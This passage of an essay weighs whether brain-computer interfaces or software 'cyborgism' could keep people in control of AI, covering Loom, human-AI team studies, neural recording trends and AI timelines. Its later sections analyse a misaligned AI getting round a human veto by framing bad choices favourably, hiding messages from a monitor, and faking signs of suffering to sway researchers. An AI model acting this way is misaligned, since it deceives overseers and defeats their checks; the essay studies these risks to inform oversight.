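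Jiang gives an evolutionary reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt that intentions run far faster than the body. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, but their rhythms have kept much the same timing, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals. A stream of intentions running thousands of times faster than the body would need timing that brains never evolved.

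A device could add thinking capacity as well as speed. Serruya proposes a second system, built from brain-like circuits, that would develop alongside the person's brain. In Amdahl's terms, this would shrink the thinking part of the job (1 − p), which a faster link can't reduce. McConaghy's silicon "co-brain" has a similar purpose.

This is the most promising reply in principle, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the interface is the limit. Bostrom's objection also applies, because a machine that could judge for someone would already be a capable AI. People might still want it inside the skull, where it could feel like part of them. But if they couldn't follow its reasoning, they would have to trust its judgment much as they would trust that of an AI on a screen.

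### Who would gain from a faster link

The interface clearly limits people who can't speak or type, as Harrell's ninefold gain in speed shows. Once they can communicate nearly as fast as people speak, though, they face the same limits as everyone else. The interface also limits continuous control of a robotic arm or an exoskeleton, where a person needs to feel and correct a movement while making it. Touch feedback roughly halved the time Nathan Copeland took to move objects with a robotic arm.

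Healthy people would benefit most from a brain-computer interface on tasks where they know exactly what they want but are slow to express it, such as when a designer has a clear picture of a chair. An interface that could transmit that picture would save a lot of time, but no device can do this yet. For messages made of words, speaking instead of typing already provides most of the possible gain without surgery.

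Supervising an AI is among the tasks that would gain least from a faster interface, and it is the task that matters most if merging is to protect people. Approving an AI's plan or stopping it takes a single bit, which a button press can send. Finding out that the plan is bad can take hours, nearly all of them spent reading, testing and thinking.

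## Can people and AI be closely coupled through software alone?

Software coupling is close joint work between a person and an AI through screens, text and speech, without a neural device. It already counts as a merge in Altman's broad sense of the word. If judging an AI's work is the slow part of supervising it, software that helps people judge might help more than an implant, at far less risk. The most deliberate attempt at such a partnership is cyborgism, which NicholasKees and janus (2023) proposed in a post of that name on the forum LessWrong as a way to speed up AI alignment research.

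### Steering a text simulator

A language model calculates how likely each word or word fragment is to come next, given the text so far. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same opening can therefore continue in many ways, which Reynolds and McDonell pictured as a branching tree in *Multiversal views on language models* (2021).

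AI companies normally train a base model further until it answers like a helpful assistant. NicholasKees and janus preferred the base model without that training, and call it a simulator. It continues a text in the same style, whether a physics lecture or a quarrel, without any steady purpose. This makes it inventive, but it also wanders and makes things up. In cyborgism the person supplies the purpose, remembers where the text is heading and decides what to keep.

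janus built a program called Loom to make this practical. It generates several continuations at once and keeps them all as branches of a tree, so the user can return to any point and try again. Suppose a researcher wants to find weaknesses in a plan to supervise an AI by having people check a sample of its work. A base model may respond to a plain question with more questions, so she writes the opening of a document instead: the minutes of a meeting where sceptical engineers discuss the plan. She stops in the middle of the first objection.

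1. She generates six continuations of about 60 words each. Two restate the plan, one drifts off to the budget, and one complains that the reviewers won't understand what they are checking. Another says they will get tired. The last suggests that the AI might learn to recognise which tasks people check.
2. She opens the last branch and deletes a sentence citing a study that doesn't exist. The model treats its own earlier text just as it treats hers, so an invented fact would influence everything that followed.
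3. She generates three more continuations from there and keeps one, which says that the AI could behave well only on tasks resembling those that people had checked before.
4. She goes back to the branch about tired reviewers and writes a sentence to connect the two ideas. Tired reviewers pick the easy tasks, which makes the checks easier to predict.

The researcher wrote the most useful idea herself, in the last step. Reynolds and McDonell thought people were still better than the models of 2021 at merging good parts of separate branches.

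Choosing one of six continuations conveys log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, and choosing one of three conveys 1.6. The researcher's two choices added up to about 4 bits, while typing a 60-word paragraph would have conveyed nearly 400. But a few bits can steer a long text, since ten choices among eight options select one path from about a billion. janus describes the same trade-off from experience, being able to control any feature of the text but only so many at once. Reading the nine continuations would take the researcher over two minutes and each choice takes a keystroke, so an implant that sent her choices faster would save her almost no time.

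In *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide to the method, ukc10014, Jozdien and NicholasKees (2023) describe generating five to ten continuations near the start and fewer than three later on, once the direction of the text is set. janus has used as many as 100 at a single point in the text and built a tree of about 10,000 pages. Reynolds and McDonell proposed branching only where several words are likely, because if the model gives one word a probability above 99%, any alternative will probably be nonsense.

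Small errors build up as the model responds to its own output. A strange turn need not spoil a story, but one false claim in a scientific paper makes the model more likely to continue it as a bad paper. *The Compleat Cybornaut* counts technical alignment research as writing that tolerates fewer errors, which is awkward for a method designed to help with that research. The guide also warns that people who know little about a subject will struggle to write a good opening or notice mistakes.

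### Why its proponents thought it was safer

NicholasKees and janus were responding to OpenAI's plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI assistants. A good research assistant has to pursue a goal, think coherently for a long time, keep track of the real world and work reliably, all of which base models did badly. But an AI capable of escaping human control would need the same abilities, so building a better assistant also helps to build such an AI. The two proposed leaving the model weak in these abilities and having people supply them instead.

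They also argued that an agent's preferences influence its thinking from deep inside a neural network, where people can't easily inspect them, while with a simulator only the person steers. In the comments, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of. NicholasKees agreed that this was critical and called keeping the human fully in control "the whole point". Another commenter noted that some steering also happens inside the model. In the example, the researcher could choose only among objections the model had produced, and she would never know about a better one it left out.

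### What worried them

NicholasKees and janus admitted that much of the evidence was anecdotal. janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, and that the main benefit was a better understanding of how language models behave. That understanding is useful to a safety researcher, but it is a much smaller benefit than faster research.

NicholasKees and janus worried more that the same tools could help people trying to build more capable AI. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use software, but expected these barriers to fail if the tools worked well. Developers would also be tempted to record how people steer the model and then automate the steering. They compared this to improving a missile. Engineers can improve its shape and the way people aim it, but it becomes much more accurate when it steers itself.

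The method could also change the person using it. One commenter described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, as a player stops noticing a game controller, and warned of sleepless nights and spirals of negative thinking. janus had experienced the same merging and designed interfaces to encourage it. Seeing several continuations at once helped janus stay detached, because each was clearly only one of many things the model might have written. janus advised that only psychologically healthy people try the method.

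This sounds much like the third arrangement called merging, in which an AI feels like part of the self, and it needed only text on a screen. Two people's accounts can't show how common the experience is, but they do suggest a way for someone's thinking to drift unnoticed. A user who keeps choosing the continuations that feel right will get their own ideas back in better prose, and may mistake this for independent support. Reynolds and McDonell also found that in early versions of the interface, when generating text was easy and editing it was hard, users became passive and let the model do nearly all the writing.

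### After autonomous agents spread

Cyborgism relied on useful AI continuing to need constant human steering. In 2025 programmers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out a whole task from a short instruction. *Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay from January 2025, advised safety researchers to prepare to coordinate large groups of AI agents. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described starting several research agents and then going for a hike while they read thousands of papers. He still chose the questions but no longer selected each paragraph of the AI's output.

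Loom survives as a niche tool. The open-source version, socketteer's *loom*, is labeled experimental. celeste's *Loom* (2023), a version for the note-taking program Obsidian, had about 6,300 total downloads and only one on the day of the count. Companies mostly release models trained as assistants, whose continuations are too similar for branching to be worthwhile. The proponents have moved to related work. NicholasKees helped create Pantheon, an interface in which AI-generated thoughts respond to a person thinking out loud, and then co-founded Mosaic Labs, which is building a platform for better group discussions. janus works with Anima Labs, a nonprofit research institute whose members discuss the inner lives of digital minds in *A conversation with Anima Labs* (2026).

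### Do people and AI do better together?

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mix of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to a better method of working with the computers.

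Teams of people and chess programs outperformed programs playing alone for years. In a 2014 tournament, the teams won 53 games and the programs won 42, according to Kevin Kelly in *Wired*. But as the programs improved, people who overruled them were increasingly likely to be wrong. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw, which leaves people very little to add.

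Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for the same pattern elsewhere in a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
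|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before AI agents were common, and mostly had people make a decision with an AI's advice. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, which are closer to cyborgism and where human-AI teams did relatively better.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a person can go from helping to harming without getting any worse. Suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases, and a reviewer fixes a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share f of its correct answers. The team is then right in a share

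T = a + (1 − a)c − af

A reviewer who corrects 50% of an AI's mistakes and spoils 5% of its correct answers raises the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time to 86%. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 94%, because they spoil more answers than they correct. To keep raising accuracy, reviewers must overrule the AI less often as it improves, or get much better at recognising its mistakes.

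### Measuring programmers

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two controlled trials of AI in programming. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, experts in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

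The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Developers running several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated savings of between 5% and 25% depending on the context.

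People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent estimated working three times as fast with AI and a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

Both trials compared programmers with and without AI but didn't test the AI on its own, so they can't show how much the programmer still contributed. The change from a slowdown to a probable time saving in about a year suggests AI was becoming more useful to programmers. Chess had a similar stage, which lasted well over a decade after Deep Blue. Nobody knows how long it will last in other work, but AI agents are improving much faster than chess programs did.

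Measures of speed and accuracy also leave out the reason for having a supervisor, which is to check that the AI is pursuing the right goal. A chess program doesn't need this check because everyone agrees on what it means to win, but an AI agent may. The check can be worthwhile even if the supervisor sometimes spoils good work. However, it slows companies down while they compete, and the software company that let nearly a third of its code changes skip human review chose to avoid that delay.

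### Software or an implant?

| | Software | Implant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free or a subscription, for most uses | Brain surgery and years of technical support |
| Reversibility | Stop using it | Another operation, with some damage to tissue |
| Speed of adoption | Months | Neuralink: "30+" people in nearly three years |
| Consent | Terms of service, sometimes an employer's instructions | Formal consent under the rules for medical trials |

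Software's biggest advantage over brain implants is how quickly people can adopt it. By February 2026, a year after its release, Claude Code was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, where many programmers store their code, according to METR. An improved model can reach all its users in a day, while an improved electrode requires surgery on each person.

Reliance on AI software is harder to reverse than it looks. METR offered developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they had chosen themselves, and some refused because they would have had to do half of the tasks without AI. They could still program without it but were no longer willing to. One compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

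Consent is the one area where implants may have an advantage over software, at least for now. People in implant trials are told the risks and can refuse without losing their jobs. Software is much easier to start using, and a person may come to depend on it without ever deciding to. Employers can also require its use, as the software company did when it told its engineers to double their output with AI.

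Software coupling could eventually be combined with brain-computer interfaces. NicholasKees and janus imagined training a personal model on each user's choices, then adding EEG and eye tracking to give it a richer signal than text. People could develop much of that kind of partnership before anyone had to put electrodes in a healthy brain, and could stop if it changed them in ways they didn't like.

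## Could high-bandwidth interfaces arrive before AI outpaces people?

People can link themselves to AI through software in a few months, but the stronger kinds of merging need implants that nobody has built. Musk and McConaghy hope to have them while people still have some influence over AI, but past growth in neural recording gives little reason to expect this. At the historical rate, an implant with a million channels is about seventy years away, while forecasts of AI that beats human experts range from 2027 to around 2050.

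### Seven years per doubling

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years over five decades. That is slower than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, writes that their best fit to 56 studies was 7.4 years. Stevenson and Kording also projected that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, and Musacchio judges that this has largely come true.

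Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. Stevenson had revised his to six years, according to xcorr's neuroscience blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). The post got 4.5 years from a model that gives more weight to the largest recordings, most of them recent. A model in which progress itself accelerates gave 3.6 years, and a million neurons by 2045. Stevenson reran the analysis with different assumptions and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, though his lab's page of new records, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven.

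Optical imaging has grown faster, doubling in a little under two years by the same post's estimate, partly because the phone and telecoms industries have made light sensors cheap. But like optogenetics, it would need gene therapy in people and have to cope with scattered light.

Most of these records come from animals. Neuropixels, a silicon probe with nearly 1,000 recording sites, can follow more than 500 neurons in a mouse, according to Scientific American. Implants for people have to last for years without doing much damage, and their electrode counts have grown at about the same pace. Matthew Nagle's array had 96 electrodes in 2004 and Noland Arbaugh's implant had 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. Those are the numbers implanted, and many of Arbaugh's electrodes soon stopped working.

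Neuralink plans to increase channel counts much faster. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* gives Neuralink's roadmap as more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Going from 1,024 to 25,000 by the end of 2028 would mean doubling the count about every five months.

### How long to a million channels?

If an implant starts at 1,024 channels and the count doubles every d years, the time it takes to reach N channels is

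years = d × log₂(N / 1,024)

Reaching a million channels would take ten doublings, and reaching a hundred million would take about 16.6. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. A doubling time of seven years is roughly the historical rate, three years is a little faster than the most optimistic fit for electrodes, and one year is faster than any rate on record.

| Target | Doublings | Every 7 years | Every 3 years | Every year |
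|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million channels | 10 | 70 years (2096) | 30 years (2056) | 10 years (2036) |
| 100 million channels | 16.6 | 116 years (2142) | 50 years (2076) | 17 years (2043) |

Nobody knows how many channels merging would take. Sending commands faster may take a few hundred, since Casey Harrell copies sentences almost perfectly with 256 electrodes. Kurzweil's plan needs at least a million connections. One advocate of implants that raise intelligence argued in 2026 that working memory, extra thinking capacity and telepathy would take a few hundred million, because the device would have to exchange signals with the brain in the form the brain itself uses.

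Electrode counts will probably fall behind this trend before they reach 100 million. Neuralink's implant samples each of its 1,024 electrodes about 20,000 times a second, producing about 200 million bits of raw signal a second. At the same rate, 100 million electrodes would produce about 20 trillion. Compressing the signal on the chip would help, but the chip would heat the surrounding tissue, which can tolerate a rise of only about 2°C. The same advocate expected such an implant to need optical fibres, an outside power supply and probably liquid cooling, all passing through the skull, and doubted that regulators would accept it.

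### From trial to shop

Even a working device takes years to reach people. Neuralink took about seven years from its founding to its first patient and almost three more to get permission for a pivotal trial. If that trial takes two years and the FDA's review takes one (both guesses), people with ALS could buy the implant around the end of 2029.

Healthy people would get implants later than patients. The FDA approves a device for a stated use after weighing its risks against its benefit to the people who will use it, and nobody has yet measured any benefit for healthy people. American doctors may use an approved device for other purposes, so a few healthy people might find a willing surgeon before the FDA approves that use. A large increase in channels would also call for new safety evidence, so each generation of implants would spend years in trials.

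Musk's hope of billions of human-AI "symbiotes" depends as much on how many people have implants as on how many channels each implant has. Neuralink has implanted a little over 30 people. Even if that total doubled every year, it would take 25 years, until 2051, to reach a billion.

### How fast AI is moving

METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, that length rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, task length would double about twenty times while the number of neurons recorded doubled once, though the two measure different things.

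Those three forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described superhuman AI arriving within two years. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

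The November update was much larger. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running at about twice its earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Under the group's most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of AI providing that much speed-up by November was less than 4%.

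All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that an AI company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their simpler methods extend recent trends in a straight line or an exponential, and most give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence that AI is speeding up research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell how much. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and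 worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

Ramez Naam guessed in 2017 that healthy people might wait 50 years for a brain implant, and he is also sceptical about the speed of AI. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmarks with records of AI use inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

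A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or less than two years at METR's pace, so by itself it would only delay things. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and part of the gap exists because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist inside the company would be quicker.

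Larger panels expect a much later date. In June 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. Some of the panel's shorter-range forecasts already look slow. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030, but by Naam's account, AI had already reached four-hour tasks in early 2026, one doubling short of that mark.

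These forecasts leave different amounts of time for interfaces to improve. Starting from 1,024 channels, implants would have about 1,130 by the end of 2027 if counts double every seven years, and 2,048 if they double every year. By 2050 they would have about 11,000 at the seven-year rate, 260,000 at the three-year rate and far more than 100 million at the one-year rate. High-bandwidth interfaces would arrive before AI outpaces people only if AI progress is slow and neurotechnology advances much faster than it has so far.

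### What people building interfaces expect

In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* (2026), Merge Labs co-founder Alex Blania says the company's work "will probably take many years" and still carries a lot of scientific risk. He and his colleagues had surveyed the field and decided that "nothing right now is actually on the path". Their plan to replace electrodes with molecules would probably need gene therapy. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and the company will test it on patients before offering it to the public.

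The advocate who wanted hundreds of millions of connections thought Merge Labs' goals came closest, and guessed that its technology was at least ten years away with massive help from AI, or 30 years away without it. Matthew MacDougall, a neurosurgeon who has worked at Neuralink, doubts that any electrodes he can foresee "in our lifetimes" will reach enough of the brain for broad enhancement, according to Newsday.

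In 2025, Musk's company Neuralink set a goal of building a full-brain interface by 2028 that would closely integrate the brain with AI, according to TradingKey's *Musk Reignites the Brain-Computer Interface Revolution*. Neuralink's devices still record from one small region at a time.

Bashkansky, the Conduit researcher, calls her dates optimistic but highly plausible. She imagines a thought-reading headband in 2027, then AI models in 2030 that take the headband's internal signals directly, without turning them into text first, so that people can send mental images. By then, Conduit would have started work on implants and on writing to the brain. In her 2035 scene, AI feels like a sixth sense that supplies flashes of intuition. She expects general reading from the brain to make general writing to it far easier to learn, but a headband that only reads can't stimulate neurons precisely, so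 the 2035 scene depends on a device she doesn't describe.

Set in order, the dated predictions look like this:

| Date | What would happen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Headbands turn healthy people's thoughts into messages | Bashkansky |
| 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues |
| 2028 | A full-brain interface integrated with AI | Neuralink, in TradingKey |
| 2035 | Devices write intuitions into the brain | Bashkansky |
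| 2045 | Electrodes record a million neurons at once | xcorr |
| 2047–2050 | AGI | Forecasting Research Institute |

The sources make different assumptions, and the interface dates come mostly from people with a company to promote. Even so, in the most optimistic detailed forecast, an interface that could write thoughts arrives eight years after the AI Futures Project's date for superhuman AI researchers.

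### What could change the order

AI might speed up neurotechnology by improving decoders, designing proteins faster and reducing the power chips use. OpenAI says it will accelerate Merge Labs' work in bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering. Tests in animals and people are harder to speed up. Suppose a new implant takes 15 years to get from first design to healthy buyers, with five for design and analysis and ten for animal tests, surgery, recruitment and follow-up. If AI made design and analysis ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 10.5 years. AI might also shorten the testing by choosing better designs to test, but it couldn't shorten a five-year study of whether an electrode keeps working.

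The AI most likely to do decades of neuroscience in a few years is a superhuman researcher, but merging was supposed to happen before such AI existed. People would also be trusting a system they can't fully check to design the device that goes into their heads. Less capable AI could help earlier and more safely, but would probably save less time.

A non-invasive breakthrough would do more for adoption than any improvement in implants. Bashkansky wants to avoid surgery because "Few people want a chip in their brain!", and companies already sell simple EEG headbands without medical approval. A headband that decoded words well could reach millions of people within a few years. It would let them send commands to computers faster, but that is the improvement that helps least with supervising AI.

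Investment is rising quickly, though more slowly than the length of tasks AI can complete. Venture funding for neurotechnology grew from $293 million to $2.3 billion in the decade to 2025, according to Newsday, which means it doubled about every 3.4 years. Friendlier regulators could also save some time, as China's early approval of NEO suggests, though NEO is a simple device for patients.

The remaining option is to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project assumes in its 2027 dates that nobody does so deliberately, but it wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A ten-year delay would take implants from 1,024 channels to about 2,800 at the historical rate, 10,000 if the count doubled every three years, and a million if it doubled every year. But the delay would also give researchers ten more years to work on alignment directly, which doesn't require surgery.

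## Would merging with an AI make it share human goals?

Even if the devices worked and arrived in time, the case for merging would still depend on the combined system continuing to want what the person wants. An AI gets its goals from training, which sets the numbers inside it, called weights, and connecting the trained AI to a brain doesn't change them. The link can carry instructions, as a keyboard can. Changing what the AI pursues would require using the link's signals to retrain it or to take decisions away from it.

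Advocates rarely explain what that something would be, so niplav worked out the possibilities. One way to compare them is to imagine a woman who runs a factory and has a direct link to an AI that buys its parts. The AI's training rewarded low prices, but she also wants suppliers who treat their workers decently.

### Four jobs for the person

A person merged with an AI could be the source of its reward. The AI describes possible outcomes, she rates them, and it looks for ways to reach those she rates highest. Companies already train AI assistants on ratings that people give with mouse clicks. But the AI learns to produce outcomes she rates highly, which are the outcomes she wants only if she understands what she is rating. For example, she may give a supplier a high rating for a spotless inspection report if she doesn't know the report is false. Reading her values directly from her brain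 would avoid the ratings, but niplav doubts that brains store people's final aims separately from their habits and their means of reaching those aims.

She could do the long-term planning, deciding where the factory should be in five years, while the AI compares quotes and places orders, looking only a step or two ahead. This would give a person the part of the work where a wrong goal may do the most damage. It does more than the other arrangements to make the goals hers, but it also deliberately makes the AI less capable, which is far from what Musk describes. It would also require an AI that doesn't plan far ahead, and telling it not to wouldn't guarantee that.

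A person merged with an AI could veto any of its orders. This would limit what the AI can do without changing its goals, and the person could only block a bad order if they recognised it as bad.

Or she could monitor the AI's reasoning as it happens and step in when she notices something wrong, such as a message hidden in innocent-looking text. But an AI that reasons in words at 100 a second produces 6,000 a minute, about 25 times as many as an adult can read. To keep up, she would need a device that wrote the reasoning into her brain in a form she could understand at that speed, and no such device exists. She could ask another AI to summarise the reasoning, but then she would depend on that AI.

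### Is merging only faster interaction?

Someone at a keyboard can do all four jobs by clicking ratings, typing plans, pressing a cancel button and reading the AI's reasoning on a screen. niplav concludes that implants offer no new way to align an AI. If no known kind of interaction makes an AI share human goals, faster versions of the same kinds won't either.

This seems right for devices that only read from the brain, but it is less certain for devices that write to it. In *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, Serruya (2026) asks whether engineers could connect the middle layers of a language model to the fusiform gyrus, a brain region that sorts what people see into categories. That might be more intuitive than typing prompts or studying coloured maps of the model's activity. If it let a person sense the AI's internal states, it would do something no keyboard can. Serruya proposes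 the idea as a way to help a man who lost his speech, and nobody has tested it. An AI with its own goals might also learn to produce reassuring sensations, just as it might learn to write reassuring text.

### How long would a tenfold gain last?

The argument that did most to keep niplav sceptical is about growth. If a link makes people twice as fast at supervising an AI, the advantage is gone as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable. In general, if capability doubles every d months and people become k times as fast, the gain lasts

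time bought = d × log₂ k

The AI cancels out a tenfold gain after about 3.3 doublings, since log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. The table uses doubling times of four months, roughly the recent pace for the length of task AI can complete, and one year, which is much slower. The smallest gain, 1.6 times, is about the most that a perfect speech decoder could offer someone who read every sentence before sending it.

| Gain in the person's speed | Doublings of AI capability | Time bought, doubling every 4 months | Time bought, doubling every year |
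|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.7 | 3 months | 8 months |
| 2 times | 1 | 4 months | 1 year |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 13 months | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 3.3 years | 10 years |

This picture simplifies a great deal. It puts a person's speed and an AI's capability on one scale, which no benchmark does. It also assumes that a link speeds up all of supervision, when it speeds up only the communication. For the lawyer whose typing took 10% of her hour, even a perfect interface would gain less than three weeks at the four-month pace.

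In the formula, the gain is a single jump. If interfaces kept improving as fast as the AI, people could keep their position. But electrode counts have grown far more slowly than AI's abilities.

The formula may be too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that an AI twice as capable takes twice as much work to check. Some work is much easier to check than to produce, such as a mathematical proof in which a computer can verify every step. If the work of checking grew only as the square root of capability, a tenfold gain would last 6.6 doublings instead of 3.3. But someone who can't understand a plan won't understand it any better at ten times the speed, so for that person the gain might not last at all.

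Thirteen months could still be valuable if researchers were close to a working alignment method and used the time to finish it. niplav would prefer supervision to be a second line of defence, the first being that the AI tolerates supervision, but most arguments for merging start from the assumption that it doesn't.

### Getting round the person

If the factory's AI cares only about low prices, the woman's veto is an obstacle to it. Suppose that an order is worth 100 by the AI's own measure, and there is a 30% chance that she will block it. If the AI leaves her veto alone, it can expect 70. If it can get round her at a cost of 5, it can expect 95. Getting round her pays whenever

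chance of a veto × value of the order > cost of getting round it

The AI could do this without harming her, and the easiest way may be to describe a bad supplier in terms she is likely to approve.

This reasoning applies to what niplav calls a maximiser, an AI that weighs every option by how well it serves a fixed goal. He assumed that advanced AI would be a maximiser because he found the mathematics of the alternatives unsatisfactory. Real systems may not weigh every option this way. An AI that valued carrying out the order only because she had asked for it would gain nothing by getting round her.

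A link that writes to her brain would give an AI like this a new way to steer her. People have some defences against verbal manipulation because they have always had to deal with it, but the brain has had no similar chance to develop defences against interference with its neurons. Brain regions also work together so closely that interfering with one may affect others. Engineers could restrict the link to a few bits and a few regions, but that would make it less useful. A read-only link would remove this way of steering her, although the AI would still learn more about how she thinks.

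For now, a misaligned AI could do little to a person's judgment through a brain implant, because today's devices can produce a touch or a spot of light but not a belief. The danger would grow as the devices improve. The versions of merging in which the AI feels like part of the self need to write the most information into the brain, so they would also give a misaligned AI the most direct access to the person's judgment. A device that only carries commands out of the brain doesn't expose it in this way.

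Someone without an implant isn't fully safe from manipulation either. niplav imagines an AI that understands the tools researchers use to inspect it and changes its own weights to make those tools show signs of suffering, so that the researchers will feel sorry for it.

### Does the AI have to be aligned already?

The researcher Carl Shulman combined these objections in a comment quoted under niplav's post, writing that creating an aligned AI through a BCI "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". If the AI already shares human goals, people don't need the link for safety, and the AI could help them build one later if they wanted it. If the AI doesn't share those goals, the link gives it better access to people.

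Many AI systems fall between these two cases. An AI that is too weak to outwit its supervisors can still have learned a wrong goal. If a brain-computer link helped the supervisors notice sooner, they could retrain the system before building a stronger one. Repeating this with each generation might keep some mistakes from reaching a dangerous AI. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on supervisors missing problems because they see the evidence too slowly. The code reviewers described earlier could see a change on their screens at once and still needed time to understand it.

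Merging also looks safer if the AI works like a tool, with no aims beyond the current request. It would be more like giving a person a better calculator, and the pair would have the person's goals. Proponents of cyborgism relied on the same reasoning when they chose text simulators over agents, but agents have since become common.

Altman hopes that people and AI will belong to one team. One way this could work is for an AI to need its person in order to function, which would give it a reason to keep that person well. Licklider's fig tree and its insect depend on each other in this way. But software, unlike a person, can be copied to another computer. To make the dependence mutual, designers would have to build an AI that stopped working without signals from its person, and a capable AI with other goals would have a reason to remove that restriction.

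Shared fate could still reduce conflict from the human side, because people who felt that an AI was part of them would be less likely to attack or restrict it. That would be good if the AI deserved their trust and dangerous if it didn't.

### Would cleverer people solve alignment?

Merging could also help indirectly, by making people better at solving the alignment problem for AI that remains separate. For example, niplav suggests that a device might let someone hold about eleven items in mind at once instead of seven, or let a researcher send a complete mental model to a colleague instead of explaining it, though no existing device can do either.

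The people building more powerful AI would want the same devices. Suppose alignment needs another 20 years of research at today's speed, and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If everyone works twice as fast, alignment takes 10 years and dangerous AI takes 5. Alignment still comes too late, and governments have half as long to prepare. If only alignment researchers work twice as fast, both take 10 years.

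So the benefit depends on who gets the devices. niplav suggests that a company with a long lead, such as Neuralink, could supply them only to groups working on alignment. That looks unlikely now that Neuralink has connected an implant to Grok, the model made by Musk's own AI company.

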